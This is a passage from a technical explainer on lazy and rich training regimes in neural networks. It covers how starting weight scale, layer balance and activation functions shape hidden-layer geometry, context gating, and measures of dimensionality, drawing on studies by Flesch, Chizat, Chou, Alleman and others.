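All three networks fit the example perfectly. Training increases the hidden activity tenfold when the weights start at 0.1, but barely changes it when they start at 10.

The learning curves differ too. The output f rises at rate 2(s² + f)(1 − f). When s is large, s² dominates the first bracket and the error shrinks exponentially from the first step. When s is small, the output barely moves at first and then accelerates, so its curve is S-shaped. The output takes about twice as long to reach half its target from s = 0.01 as from s = 0.1.

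Subtracting the starting output is essential here. Without it, a network with u = v = 10 would start with an output of 100 and would have to shrink both weights to 1, which is too large a change to count as lazy training. Wide networks can start with a modest output without subtraction because the contributions of their random units largely cancel.

### The starting scale also selects the solution

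Woodworth and colleagues put many such chains side by side, one per input, and trained them on fewer examples than there were inputs, so many solutions fitted the data. They proved that large, equal starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while very small ones lead to the smallest sum of absolute values. For a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2, the lazy solution, reached from large starting weights, gives the inputs coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4. The rich solution, reached from very small ones, gives them 1 and 0, dropping the second input, which isn't needed to fit the target.

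If r of d inputs determine the target, the rich solution needs a number of examples proportional to r·log d, and the lazy one needs a number proportional to d, so the rich solution needs fewer when r is much smaller than d. But it is harder to reach, because moderately large starting weights already give nearly the lazy solution, whereas a two-layer chain may need exponentially small starting weights to give nearly the rich one. With three or more layers, the weights don't have to be nearly as small.

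They found a similar transition in ordinary networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 5,000 hidden ReLUs misclassified about 1.4% of new digits when they multiplied the standard starting weights by 2 or less, and about 2.4% when they multiplied them by 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave an error of 2.7%. All the fully trained networks classified every training digit correctly, so the difference could not be seen in training accuracy.

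The gap was much larger in the image-classification experiments of Chizat and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a widened version of the convolutional network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. Methods with fixed, unlearned features reached 82% to 84%. The lazy network did worse partly because it failed to fit the training data, on which its accuracy was only 61.0%. Lazy training therefore worked badly for this network, but the difference in test accuracy overstates how much worse fixed features generalise.

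### Width, layer balance and other controls

The effect of width depends on the factor that multiplies each hidden unit's contribution to the output. With m units and a factor of 1/√m, changing the output by 1 requires each unit to shift by only about 1/√m, because m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1, so wider networks are lazier. With a factor of 1/m, each unit has to shift by about 1 however wide the network is. Smaller starting weights can also offset greater width. When Woodworth and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 10-by-10 matrix from 60 known entries, it changed from rich to lazy where the width times the squared scale of the starting weights was about 1.

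Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, puts these choices on a single scale. For wide networks that train stably, with hidden units of ordinary size, the only free choice is how fast the hidden update grows with the width n. The update to a hidden pattern has size nʳ, with r between 0 and ½, while the pattern has size √n. Leaving constants aside, a layer of 10,000 units changes by 1% at r = 0, by 10% at r = ¼ and by an amount comparable to its own size at r = ½. The lazy end is the tangent-kernel regime, and the rich end is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The transition is smooth at any finite width, but in the limit of infinite width every setting below ½ becomes lazy. Varying the width while holding the output multiplier fixed therefore changes the richness as well.

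Layers can also learn at different speeds. In the two-weight model, the gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so a large output weight speeds up learning in the hidden layer. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, showed that training preserves the quantity

δ = ηᵤv² − ηᵥu²

where ηᵤ and ηᵥ are the learning rates of the two weights. Changing the learning rates thus has much the same effect as changing the relative size of the weights. Suppose the rates are equal, the target is again 1 and the weights start at u = 0 and v = 10. They end near 0.1 and 10.0005, so nearly all the learning happens in the hidden weight. If they start at u = 10 and v = 0 instead, nearly all of it happens in the readout. The kernel grows by only 0.02% in both cases.

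Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the corresponding problem for linear networks with many units, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Their parameter λ is positive when the readout weights are larger than the hidden weights, negative when they are smaller, and zero when the two are balanced. Suppose the task links inputs to outputs along two directions, one twice as strong as the other. Their solution gives these ratios between the variances of the hidden activity along the two directions:

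| Layer balance | λ | Variance ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hidden weights | −10 | 1.03 |
| Balanced | 0 | 2 |
| Larger readout weights | 10 | 3.9 |

With large readout weights, the hidden layer follows the structure of the task even though the kernel barely changes. This structure also helps networks generalise. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on living things arranged in a hierarchy, then taught the networks a new property of one item. Networks with balanced weights or larger readout weights generalised the property along the hierarchy, but networks with large hidden weights did not.

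ReLU networks behave differently because rotating a unit's input weights changes which inputs activate it, and therefore changes the kernel. In Kunin and colleagues' experiments, initial weights with a small overall scale but relatively large readout weights led to fast, rich learning. On a task resembling XOR, a lazy network reweighted its units without moving the boundaries at which they switched on. Rich networks first moved these boundaries while their output stayed near zero, then fitted the data.

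Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, also weakens the influence of the starting weights. In the two-weight model it shrinks u² − v² exponentially, so any imbalance between the layers fades. Given enough time, weight decay favours the same sparse solutions as small starting weights do. The smallest value of u² + v² that gives a product β is 2|β|, so penalising squared weights amounts to penalising the absolute value of the product.

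In recurrent networks, learning also depends on the rank of the starting connections, which is the number of independent directions in which they transmit activity. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied this rank in networks of 300 units trained on standard neuroscience tasks such as perceptual decisions. Earlier work had found that weights change more when the starting rank is low. Chou and colleagues found that low-rank networks also began with less separable activity patterns and caught up with the others by the end of training, so part of what looks like richer learning is recovery from a worse starting point.

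### What the usual diagnostics miss

The simplest diagnostic is the relative weight change, ‖Wₜ − W₀‖/‖W₀‖, where Wₜ holds the weights at time t. It can be small even when learning is rich, because a ReLU unit's input weights, if tiny, can change direction completely without moving far. Kunin and colleagues found large changes in which units were active alongside small changes in the weights. Chizat and colleagues measured changes in activation directly, using the share of units that respond to the same inputs after training as before, which averaged 100% in their linearised networks.

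A second diagnostic is the kernel distance, which compares the tangent kernels at the start and at time t:

1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ · ‖Kₜ‖)

Here ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The measure ignores overall scale, so it is zero for every row of the two-weight table, including the one in which the kernel grew 101-fold. It can also miss a structured hidden layer when large readout weights dominate the kernel, as in the solution by Dominé and colleagues. An early measurement would misclassify networks with large hidden weights and too few units to fit the data from their starting features, because their kernel changes only after a long lazy phase.

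Neither number shows whether the change helped with the task. Kernel–label alignment addresses this by computing CKA between the kernel and a table of the products of the correct answers, yᵢyⱼ. Researchers also apply it directly to the hidden patterns. For the idealised geometries of the running task, this gives 0.35 for the grid, 0.67 for the orthogonal geometry and 0.97 for the parallel one. The orthogonal and parallel geometries compress the irrelevant feature equally, so their scores differ only because of whether the two contexts share an axis for the answer. A low score therefore does not imply a lazy network. Alignment also does not reliably show how useful the starting features were. When Chou and colleagues made classes harder to separate by giving the input clouds more dimensions, alignment ranked the starting representations in the wrong order. They recommend manifold capacity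 instead, a measure of separability explained in a later section.

Rich learning can produce several geometries, so no single score could identify which one a network has learned. As Chou and colleagues made training richer in a two-layer network, the patterns within each class first became less spread out and lower-dimensional. With still richer training, the spread grew again while the dimensionality kept falling. In the running example, both the orthogonal and the parallel geometry would count as rich.

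### Practical networks and the effect of richness on generalisation

Standard starting weights seem to place ordinary networks between the two extremes. Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments that the usual starting scale put networks just outside the lazy regime, where they generalised well and were still fairly easy to train. In theory, the default settings of most software make training unstable in extremely wide networks. But Karkada found that a convolutional network with these settings trained stably at moderate widths, and suggests that ordinary networks may behave much like those at the rich end of the scale.

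*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) shows how much richness can matter for generalisation. Tong and Pehlevan trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs to judge whether two vectors were the same or different. They built the training pairs from a fixed set of L random vectors, called symbols, and tested the networks on new symbols. They set the richness with a parameter γ, which ranged from 0.00001 (lazy) to 1 (rich).

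Four hidden units can solve this task. Two of them add the components of both vectors, one with its sign flipped, so that one of the two is active whenever the sum is not zero. The other two do the same for the difference between the vectors. When the vectors are identical, the difference units are inactive and the readout is positive. When the vectors differ, a large negative readout weight on the difference units usually makes the readout negative. The rich networks, but not the lazy ones, learned weights of this kind, with the two halves of each unit's weight vector pointing in the same or opposite directions.

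For the rich networks, Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate accuracy on new symbols of

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 91% with three training symbols and 97% with five, whatever the length d of the vectors, and simulations agreed closely. For lazy networks, they proved that the number of symbols required grows at most in proportion to d², so doubling the length of the vectors could require up to four times as many. This is only an upper limit, but in simulations the lazy networks did need many more symbols, and more still for longer vectors.

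They then repeated the comparison with images. Richer networks needed fewer training examples to learn to match random bit patterns or five-square shapes that could be rotated. Richer networks also generally did better at judging whether two photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, belonged to the same class. However, the richest network did worst on this task, possibly because it overfitted the limited training data.

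Chou and colleagues found a similar limit when they reused a hidden layer for a new task. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a new linear readout on CIFAR-100. Moderate richness improved accuracy on the new classes, but the richest training sharply reduced it, without a matching drop on the original classes. In the richest networks, the patterns within each new class were more spread out relative to the distance of the class centre from the origin. In ResNet-18, another convolutional network, the drop in accuracy instead coincided with an increase in the number of dimensions within each class.

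## What small trained networks do with the irrelevant feature

Flesch and colleagues trained the same small network many times on a context-dependent task, from different starting weights, and measured what happened to the irrelevant feature in each context. Networks that started with small hidden weights shrank that feature, while those that started with large ones kept it and still solved the task.

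### One task, two kinds of hidden layer

The network was the same as in the first section, with 27 inputs, 100 ReLUs and one linear output. It was trained to output the relevant coordinate of each of the 25 blob positions, as a number from −2 to 2. Training mixed the two contexts and lasted 10,000 steps. The scale of the initial hidden weights ranged from 0.01 to 3, with 30 networks at each setting. The initial readout weights always came from the same distribution, so reducing the scale of the hidden weights also made them smaller relative to the readout weights. According to the theory in the previous section, both changes favour rich learning.

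As expected, the hidden weights moved far from their initial values in the rich networks and much less in the lazy ones. The readout weights changed substantially in both. After training, Flesch and colleagues presented all 50 combinations of position and context and compared the hidden-layer RDM with the grid, orthogonal and parallel models.

| | Lazy (scale 3) | Rich (scale 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
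| Best-fitting model RDM | Grid | Orthogonal |
| Components holding 95% of the variance | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed for ceiling accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Learning speed | Up to ten times faster | Slower |
| Tolerance of input noise | Lower | Higher |

The parallel model fitted worst overall. The parameterised model, which can describe partial compression, gave consistent results. The irrelevant feature was more compressed in the rich networks, and the estimated rotation between contexts was close to zero. Both kinds of network also represented the contexts separately.

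For the third row of the table, Flesch and colleagues kept only the largest principal components of the hidden activity and measured the trained readout's accuracy again. The gap between eight and three is more informative than the gap between nine and six, because in a lazy network the components with the most variance are not the ones the answer depends on. For example, in the random layer worked out earlier, the readout needs the interactions between context and feature, which are only the fifth and sixth largest components.

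In a rich network, the largest components are the useful ones. An example is the four-unit network from the first section, with blob positions from −2 to 2 and a cue strong enough to silence the irrelevant units. Three equally large components hold 91.5% of the variance. They separate the two contexts, positive from negative values of a, and positive from negative values of b. The fourth component, which holds the remaining 8.5%, is the overall level of activity. The readout weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 cancel it, so removing it does not change the output.

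Learning speed could have confounded the comparison, because a slower network might need a different learning rate. Flesch and colleagues therefore repeated the training with ten learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Lazy networks learned faster and changed their weights less at every rate, and the geometries stayed the same.

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, made more difference. When networks started from the large weights that normally give lazy learning, raising the strength of the penalty in steps shrank the weights and made the representation task-specific, as the theory of weight decay would suggest.

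### How the cue removes a feature

Flesch and colleagues proposed that the network compresses the irrelevant feature by using the context cue as a gate. Input weights alone cannot do this, because each feature matters half the time and so its weights cannot simply be set to zero. If a hidden unit has a positive weight from one context input and a negative weight from the other, the negative weight can push its summed input below zero in that context, and the ReLU then outputs zero whatever the stimulus. Units with the opposite pair of weights output zero in the other context. If the units active in A respond only to a, and the units active in B respond only to b, the irrelevant feature reaches only inactive units.

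The four-unit network shows how the gate works. The table lists its units in the order +a, −a, +b, −b, and each unit receives −1 from the cue for the context in which it should be silent.

| Context | (a, b) | Sums before the ReLU | Activity after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, +1) | 1, −1, 0, −2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (+1, −1) | 1, −1, −2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | (+1, +1) | 0, −2, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
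| B | (−1, +1) | −2, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

Before the ReLU, flipping b in context A still swaps the last two sums. The sums form a grid. Flipping either feature in either context moves them a squared distance of 8, and switching only the context moves them a squared distance of 4. All the compression happens when the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero.

The cue has to be strong enough for this. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) states the condition exactly. If e is 1 when a context is on and 0 when it is off, and the feature x never exceeds C in size, then

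e·x = ReLU(x − C(1 − e)) − ReLU(−x − C(1 − e))

Two ReLUs can thus multiply a feature by an on–off signal exactly. With blob positions up to 2, an inhibitory weight of 1 would be too weak. In context A with a = 1 and b = −2, the −b unit would still have an activity of 1, so the output would be 0 instead of 1. A weak gate gives partial compression, in which extreme values of the irrelevant feature still affect the output but moderate ones do not.

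Gradient descent produced these gates in the simulations, whereas researchers had built them by hand into earlier models of cognitive control. A short calculation with the binary task suggests how they form. Early in training the output is close to zero, so the error on each example is close to the correct answer. The gradient then changes a unit's input weights in proportion to the average product of answer and input over the examples that activate the unit. For a unit active throughout context A and silent in B, that average is 1 for a and 0 for b, because b is +1 as often as −1 for each answer. The weight on a therefore increases, or decreases if the unit's readout weight is negative, while the weight on b does not change.

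Whether learning is rich or lazy depends on the size of the initial weights. If the unit started with tiny weights, the part added by training soon becomes much larger than the initial weight on b. If it started with large random weights, training makes only a small correction and the unit keeps responding to both features. This is the random solution from the first section, in which only the readout has adapted to the task.

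For a unit active in both contexts, the same calculation instead gives an average of ½ for a and ½ for b. Its weights therefore grow along the diagonal, and it comes to respond to the sum of the features regardless of context. This is the best a linear unit can do on the task.

### The gate in trained networks

Flesch and colleagues called a hidden unit task-specific if it responded to some stimuli in one context and to none in the other. In rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units were task-specific, and their input weights aligned with the feature relevant in their own context. About 35% of the active units responded in both contexts and followed the sum of the features. In lazy networks, the input weights of task-specific units pointed in many different directions.

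The weights from the two context inputs were negatively correlated across the hidden units of rich networks. The correlation was strongest among the task-specific units and grew more negative during training. Most units that came to respond in both contexts had started with strong weights of the same sign from both context inputs, and kept them. A unit's role thus seems to depend largely on the signs of its initial context weights. If these weights are drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, about half of all units begin with opposite signs.

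Flesch and colleagues silenced each group of units in turn to test whether the network relies on the gate, which correlations among weights would not show. In rich networks, silencing the task-specific units reduced accuracy to about 70%, while silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce it.

That figure is about what a network would score if it ignored the context. An output counted as correct if it was positive exactly when the target was, so 13 of the 25 positions have the same correct answer in both contexts and 12 have opposite answers. A network that ignores the context gives each position the same answer in both. It can be right both times for the 13 positions but only once for the 12, so its best possible accuracy is (13 + 6)/25, or 76%. Using the sum of the two features as the output gives exactly this accuracy.

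Two more results in Flesch and colleagues' supplement support this reading. With their task-specific units silenced, rich networks still did well on positions where the correct answer was the same in both contexts, but failed where it differed. Silencing only the units specific to one context hurt performance on that context's task but not on the other. In lazy networks, it made little difference which group of units was silenced.

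Their recurrent version of the four-unit network shows how the gate would behave while a stimulus is still arriving. If the input has strength x and the cue inhibits the irrelevant units by a smaller amount w, the relevant activity grows at rate x and the irrelevant activity at rate x − w. The model's stimulus is strongest at its onset, so the irrelevant share of the activity is largest at first and then falls. When the stimulus ends but the cue stays on, the relevant activity holds steady, while the irrelevant activity drops at rate w until it reaches w and then decays exponentially. The geometry therefore changes from grid-like to orthogonal without any change in the weights, and the network's code would look task-agnostic if measured only early in a trial.

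### Whether two contexts are a special case

Networks may not divide neatly into one group of units per context when there are more contexts. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, analysed ReLU networks by constructing an equivalent set of linear pathways, each active only for certain inputs. The mathematics of linear networks applies within each pathway, so they could predict the whole course of learning. Their networks received an object's identity and one of three contexts, and had to output some properties that always applied and others that applied in only one context.

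No unit in these networks was specific to one context. One pathway was always active and learned the average output. Three more were each active in two of the three contexts and learned the part of the output that the average missed. In the wrong context, each of these three produces errors that the other pathways learn to cancel. Networks trained with four and five contexts followed the same pattern, with one common pathway and C further pathways for C contexts, each active in C − 1 of them.

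The network favors pathways shared between contexts because they learn faster, even though it is learning features rather than relying on random ones. A linear pathway learns faster when its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated, and Jarvis and colleagues proved that leaving out inputs or outputs cannot raise the strongest correlation. Adding a second hidden layer did not remove the tendency. The network used the whole first layer in every context and did its gating in the second, where the extra pathways were again active in two contexts out of three.

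For two contexts (C = 2), the rule from Jarvis and colleagues gives one common pathway and two pathways that are each active in a single context, as in the blob networks. They derived the rule for a different task with three to five contexts, so the match is only suggestive. But it may explain why some units followed the sum of the features in every context and could be removed without harm. These units may be left over from the fast early stage in which the network learned the average answer.

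In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that specialised groups of units appear in context-dependent tasks only if the input is low-dimensional. They also describe a less visible kind of specialisation, in which each context has its own orthogonal subspace but not its own units. Blobs that differ in just two features are low-dimensional, so they probably favour separate groups. With more varied inputs, counting task-specific units could miss orthogonal subspaces that an RDM would reveal.

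### Why the parallel geometry needs another layer

Flesch and colleagues used the RDM penalty mentioned earlier to try to impose different geometries on the hidden layer. When the target was the grid or the orthogonal RDM, the hidden layer adopted that geometry. When the target was the parallel RDM, the network learned the task but settled on the orthogonal geometry, even though the parallel geometry puts the answer on a single axis and so would seem the natural end point of training. A random search over training settings did not produce the parallel geometry either.

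A single ReLU layer cannot fully compress the irrelevant feature and also be parallel, so different settings would not fix the failure. The cue only adds a constant to each unit's sum. The rest of the sum, φ(a, b), depends only on the stimulus. Suppose the constant is at least as large in context A as in B, and the unit is active in B for some stimulus with b = b₀. Under full compression, the unit's output does not depend on a in context B, so φ(a, b₀) must be the same for every a. The unit is then active at all these points in context A too, where its output cannot depend on b, so φ cannot change with b either. φ is therefore constant, and the unit encodes neither feature.

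A unit that carries a feature must therefore be silent in one of the contexts. The relevant axes of A and B then lie in separate sets of units, so the axes are perpendicular. The argument holds for images as well as for separate inputs a and b, because φ can be any function of the stimulus.

A second hidden layer removes the obstacle. One of its units can add the activity of the +a and +b units below it, and so respond to a positive answer in either context. When Flesch and colleagues added a second layer of 100 ReLUs and applied the penalty there, that layer's representation became parallel, and the first layer's became orthogonal without a penalty.

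The same order appeared in a deeper network trained without any penalty. This network, a variant of the image classifier AlexNet with five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 512 units, was trained on tree pictures like those in the human experiment. A coloured frame around each picture signalled the context, so the network also had to extract the cue from the image. The training set had 20,000 pictures, and each regime had 30 networks. In the rich networks, the early layers were grid-like, the intermediate ones orthogonal and the deepest ones parallel. In the lazy networks, all the convolutional layers kept both features regardless of context, though the fully connected layer showed some signs of task-specific coding.

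This affects how to interpret a comparison between the three model RDMs. A parallel code in one layer and an orthogonal code in another can be successive stages of one computation rather than signs of different ways of learning. Strong compression in later layers can also follow a grid in an early layer.

### ReLU and tanh units

All of these simulations used ReLUs, and the gating argument depends on units that can fall completely silent. A tanh unit, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, never does, but a strong cue can push it onto the flat part of the curve. With a cue input of 3, flipping a feature from −1 to +1 changes the unit's activity by tanh 4 − tanh 2, or about 0.035, compared with 1.52 when there is no cue input. Tanh units can therefore gate a feature, but only approximately.

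The choice of unit also affects how much task-irrelevant information about the input the network keeps. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. Both tanh and ReLU networks learned the classes. In tanh networks, the hidden layer came to reflect the classes and little else, so other groupings of the clusters became harder to decode. In ReLU networks, these other groupings became easier to decode as training went on.

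Alleman and colleagues traced the difference to the learning rule. With the readout weights held fixed, each step changes a unit's input weights w by

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is an input, εᵢ combines the output error with the unit's readout weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU the slope is 1 for inputs that activate the unit and 0 for the rest. A unit that happens to respond to one of the two clusters in its class learns only from that cluster, and its preference grows. For a tanh unit the slope is greatest near zero and small at both ends of the curve. The unit learns least from clusters that already drive it strongly and most from those that do not, so it ends up treating both clusters in a class alike.

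They checked this explanation by altering the activation functions. A ReLU with a ceiling at 1, which levels off at both ends, behaved almost exactly like tanh. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. The results depended most on whether the function levels off on one side or both.

The task can matter more than the activation function. Alleman and colleagues moved the four clusters gradually from an XOR arrangement, where the classes occupy opposite corners of a square, to one where a flat boundary separates them easily. In the XOR arrangement, neither tanh nor ReLU networks could make a single hidden layer resemble the classes. Plain XOR has no irrelevant feature to compress. According to the review by Flesch and colleagues, rich networks solve it by developing four types of unit, each with input weights that point at one of the four inputs.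 Once Alleman and colleagues made the classes slightly separable, tanh networks discarded most of the input structure, while ReLU networks changed gradually and kept clear traces of it throughout. This contrast was weaker when the training inputs were very noisy, because tanh networks then needed more separable classes before they switched.

Jarvis and colleagues found related behavior in ReLU networks. They gave the network an XOR problem in two dimensions and added a third dimension along which a gap of 2Δ separated the classes. A linear solution existed for any Δ above zero, but the network used four separate groups of units, one per example, until Δ reached about 0.82. Below that value, the four-group solution was faster to learn.

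The contrast between tanh and ReLU also appeared outside these small problems. Alleman and colleagues trained networks with five and ten hidden layers on 32 clusters with five labels, and convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, on two sets of photographs. In the deep networks, hidden layers closer to the output resembled the labels more and the inputs less, and the final layers of tanh networks resembled the labels more than those of ReLU networks did. The convolutional networks showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, though its size varied.

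In the blob simulations, by contrast, rich ReLU networks did discard information, probably because the task is balanced. For each answer, a unit gated by context receives the irrelevant feature equally often with either sign, so the feature's contributions to the gradient cancel. In the four-cluster problem, a ReLU unit that responds to one cluster receives no gradient from the other cluster in its class that could cancel the preference. ReLUs therefore sharpen whatever division of the inputs they start with, rather than always preserving or compressing them, and in the blob task the useful division is by context.

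### Inputs that vary continuously

The measurements so far used distances between separate conditions. If inputs vary smoothly, one can instead measure how far the hidden activity moves when the input changes slightly. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, did this for networks that learned logical functions of two angles, given the sine and cosine of each. For XOR, the network had to answer 1 if exactly one angle lay in the upper half of its circle.

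Their main measure is the metric, a small table calculated at every point of the input space. If z is the hidden activity and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles, its entries are

Gᵢⱼ = ∂z/∂θᵢ · ∂z/∂θⱼ

A large G₁₁ means a small change in θ₁ moves the activity a long way. An off-diagonal entry of zero means changing the two angles moves the activity in perpendicular directions.

Only the sign of the sine matters for the answer. In networks with small starting weights, the input weights on the cosines shrank to nearly zero, which determines much of the metric. If a tanh unit depends on θ₁ only through sin θ₁, the slope of its activity contains the factor cos θ₁, so G₁₁ contains cos² θ₁. This factor is largest at 0 and 180 degrees, the boundaries between the answers, and zero at 90 and 270 degrees, the centres of the two halves. The hidden layer therefore stretches the input space where a small change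 can alter the answer and squeezes it elsewhere. In networks with large starting weights, the metric was large everywhere and varied at random, and the activity spanned more dimensions.

Because 60 and 120 degrees have the same sine, a rich network gives them the same hidden activity, which helps it with angles it has never seen. When Brandon and colleagues left a region of the input space out of training, the rich networks answered correctly there and the lazy ones did not. They found the same for AND, where the answer is 1 only if both angles lie in the upper half. On AND, the curvature of the rich networks' activity surface also matched the answers, with one sign in the quadrant where the answer is 1 and the opposite sign in the other three.

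The compression here is simpler than in the context-dependent task. The cosines never matter, so the network can remove them with zero weights and doesn't need a gate. The result still shows that rich learning removes irrelevant inputs in tanh networks too. The rich XOR networks started learning only slightly later than the lazy ones, a much smaller difference than the tenfold one in the blob simulations.

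Brandon and colleagues also separated two kinds of noise. Noise added to the network's inputs harmed lazy networks more than rich ones, and the difference grew when they embedded the same angles in a higher-dimensional input space. Most input noise lies in directions that the rich network ignores, and a larger input space has more of these directions. Noise added to the angles themselves harmed both kinds of network equally, because it changes the quantity the task depends on and no hidden layer can undo that. Flesch and colleagues added noise to their images, which are the network's inputs. Their result therefore shows that rich networks resist pixel noise, but not that they handle uncertainty about the blob's position any better.

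Here too, networks with two hidden layers worked in two steps, first turning each angle into a nearly binary variable and then combining the two variables. Networks with one hidden layer did both steps at once and reached similar accuracy, but their metric was more intricate.

The usual similarity measures can miss local differences like these. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compared rich and lazy networks trained on a circular classification task. The two kinds of network were nearly identical according to canonical correlation analysis and a measure based on least-squares fits. Their similarity was low under a measure built on the metric, and most of the difference came from regions near the class boundaries.

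## Measuring dimensionality, separability and transfer

An RDM holds 28 distances for the running example and 1,225 for the blob task, and researchers usually want to describe a hidden layer with fewer numbers. Some measures count the dimensions that the activity patterns span. Others test which classifications a linear readout can learn, or whether a readout trained on some conditions still works on the rest. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same layer. The running example is small enough to calculate most of them exactly, which makes it easy to see why they differ.

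### Counting components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activity patterns vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. The simplest measure of dimensionality is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80% as a common threshold, while Flesch and colleagues used 95% for their blob networks.

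The choice of variance threshold can determine whether the retained components still solve the task. In the random ReLU layer, three components reach 80% of the variance, four reach 90% and five reach 95%. The interactions between context and feature are the fifth and sixth components, so a 90% threshold discards both, and the remaining components can't solve the task. A 95% threshold keeps one interaction, which is enough to solve it. If that interaction is context × a, the score a + b + ca equals 2a + b in context A and b in context B, so its sign is always correct.

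The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Adding a tiny nonzero eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the matrix's rank by one. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues.

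In the grid geometry, the variances along a, b and context are 1, 1 and ¼, so the participation ratio is 2.25²/2.0625, or about 2.45. In the orthogonal geometry, the variances are ½, ½ and ¼, and the ratio is about 2.78. The parallel geometry has only two axes, with variances 1 and ¼, and a ratio of 1.47. The random layer has a ratio of 3.73, although its patterns span seven dimensions.

The orthogonal code is lower-dimensional than the random layer but not lower-dimensional than the bare grid, even though it has discarded half the feature information. Compression shrinks the two largest variances and leaves the variance along the context axis unchanged, so the variance is more evenly spread. The order also depends on how far apart the contexts are. Doubling the spacing between them raises the grid's participation ratio to 3 and lowers the orthogonal code's to 2.67. The participation ratio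 can go up or down as a network compresses the irrelevant feature, so on its own it is poor evidence either way.

### Too few samples and too much noise

With real data, the eigenvalues themselves are uncertain. Chun and colleagues showed that the usual estimate of the participation ratio, from P stimuli and Q units, follows approximately

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

when all three numbers are large and the patterns have similar lengths. A true value of 50 measured with 200 stimuli and 100 neurons comes out near 29. Small samples also hide differences. With 50 stimuli and 100 neurons, true values of 50 and 200 become 20 and about 29, so a fourfold gap almost disappears.

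The bias comes from terms in which the same stimulus or the same neuron appears twice in a product. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over products of distinct stimuli and distinct neurons. To remove noise as well, they take the factors in each product from two repeated presentations, much as one does when computing cross-validated distances. In simulations with a true dimensionality of 50, their estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

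Every unit in an artificial network can be measured, so only the choice of inputs can distort the estimate of dimensionality. Chun and colleagues measured the layers of Llama 3, a large language model with 4,096 units per layer, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, but the finer differences between layers were obscured.

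Noise has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio. If every pattern in the orthogonal code carries noise with a total variance of 1, spread over a very large number of units, the ratio rises from 2.78 to about 4.6, above that of the noiseless random layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both errors in transformers, the networks behind current language models. It averages each token's activity over the texts in which the token appears, and the variation left over after averaging acts as noise. This variation differed by a factor of seven hundred across training runs. Better models vary a token's activity more from text to text, so the error is largest in the models whose dimensionality is of most interest. The remedy is again to split the data, here into two sets of texts, and use only the covariance between them.

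### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

PCA counts the linear dimensions that neural activity spans, which can differ from the number of variables the activity encodes. Jazayeri and Ostojic use a ring as their example. One angle specifies any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. Its embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions it spans, which is two for a flat ring and can be three or more for a warped one. They cite recordings of head-direction cells in mice, where the population activity formed a ring that tracked the animal's head direction but twisted through many dimensions. In their view, the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a population encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them.

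The distinction becomes useful when a and b vary continuously in the running task. Within one context, the activity in both the grid and the random layer forms a sheet with an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers determine it. Random mixing bends this sheet into extra dimensions without adding any variables. Compressing the irrelevant feature completely reduces the sheet to a line, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. If even 1% of the feature remains, the intrinsic dimension is strictly still two, so this measure detects only complete compression.

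This all-or-nothing quality is a problem when data are noisy. TwoNN, a popular estimator, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, and noise can obscure the structure at such short range. In a simulation where the signal was about three times as strong as the noise, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the intrinsic dimension. A local version of their corrected participation ratio recovered the true value when the neighbourhoods were small.

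### What a low-variance dimension costs

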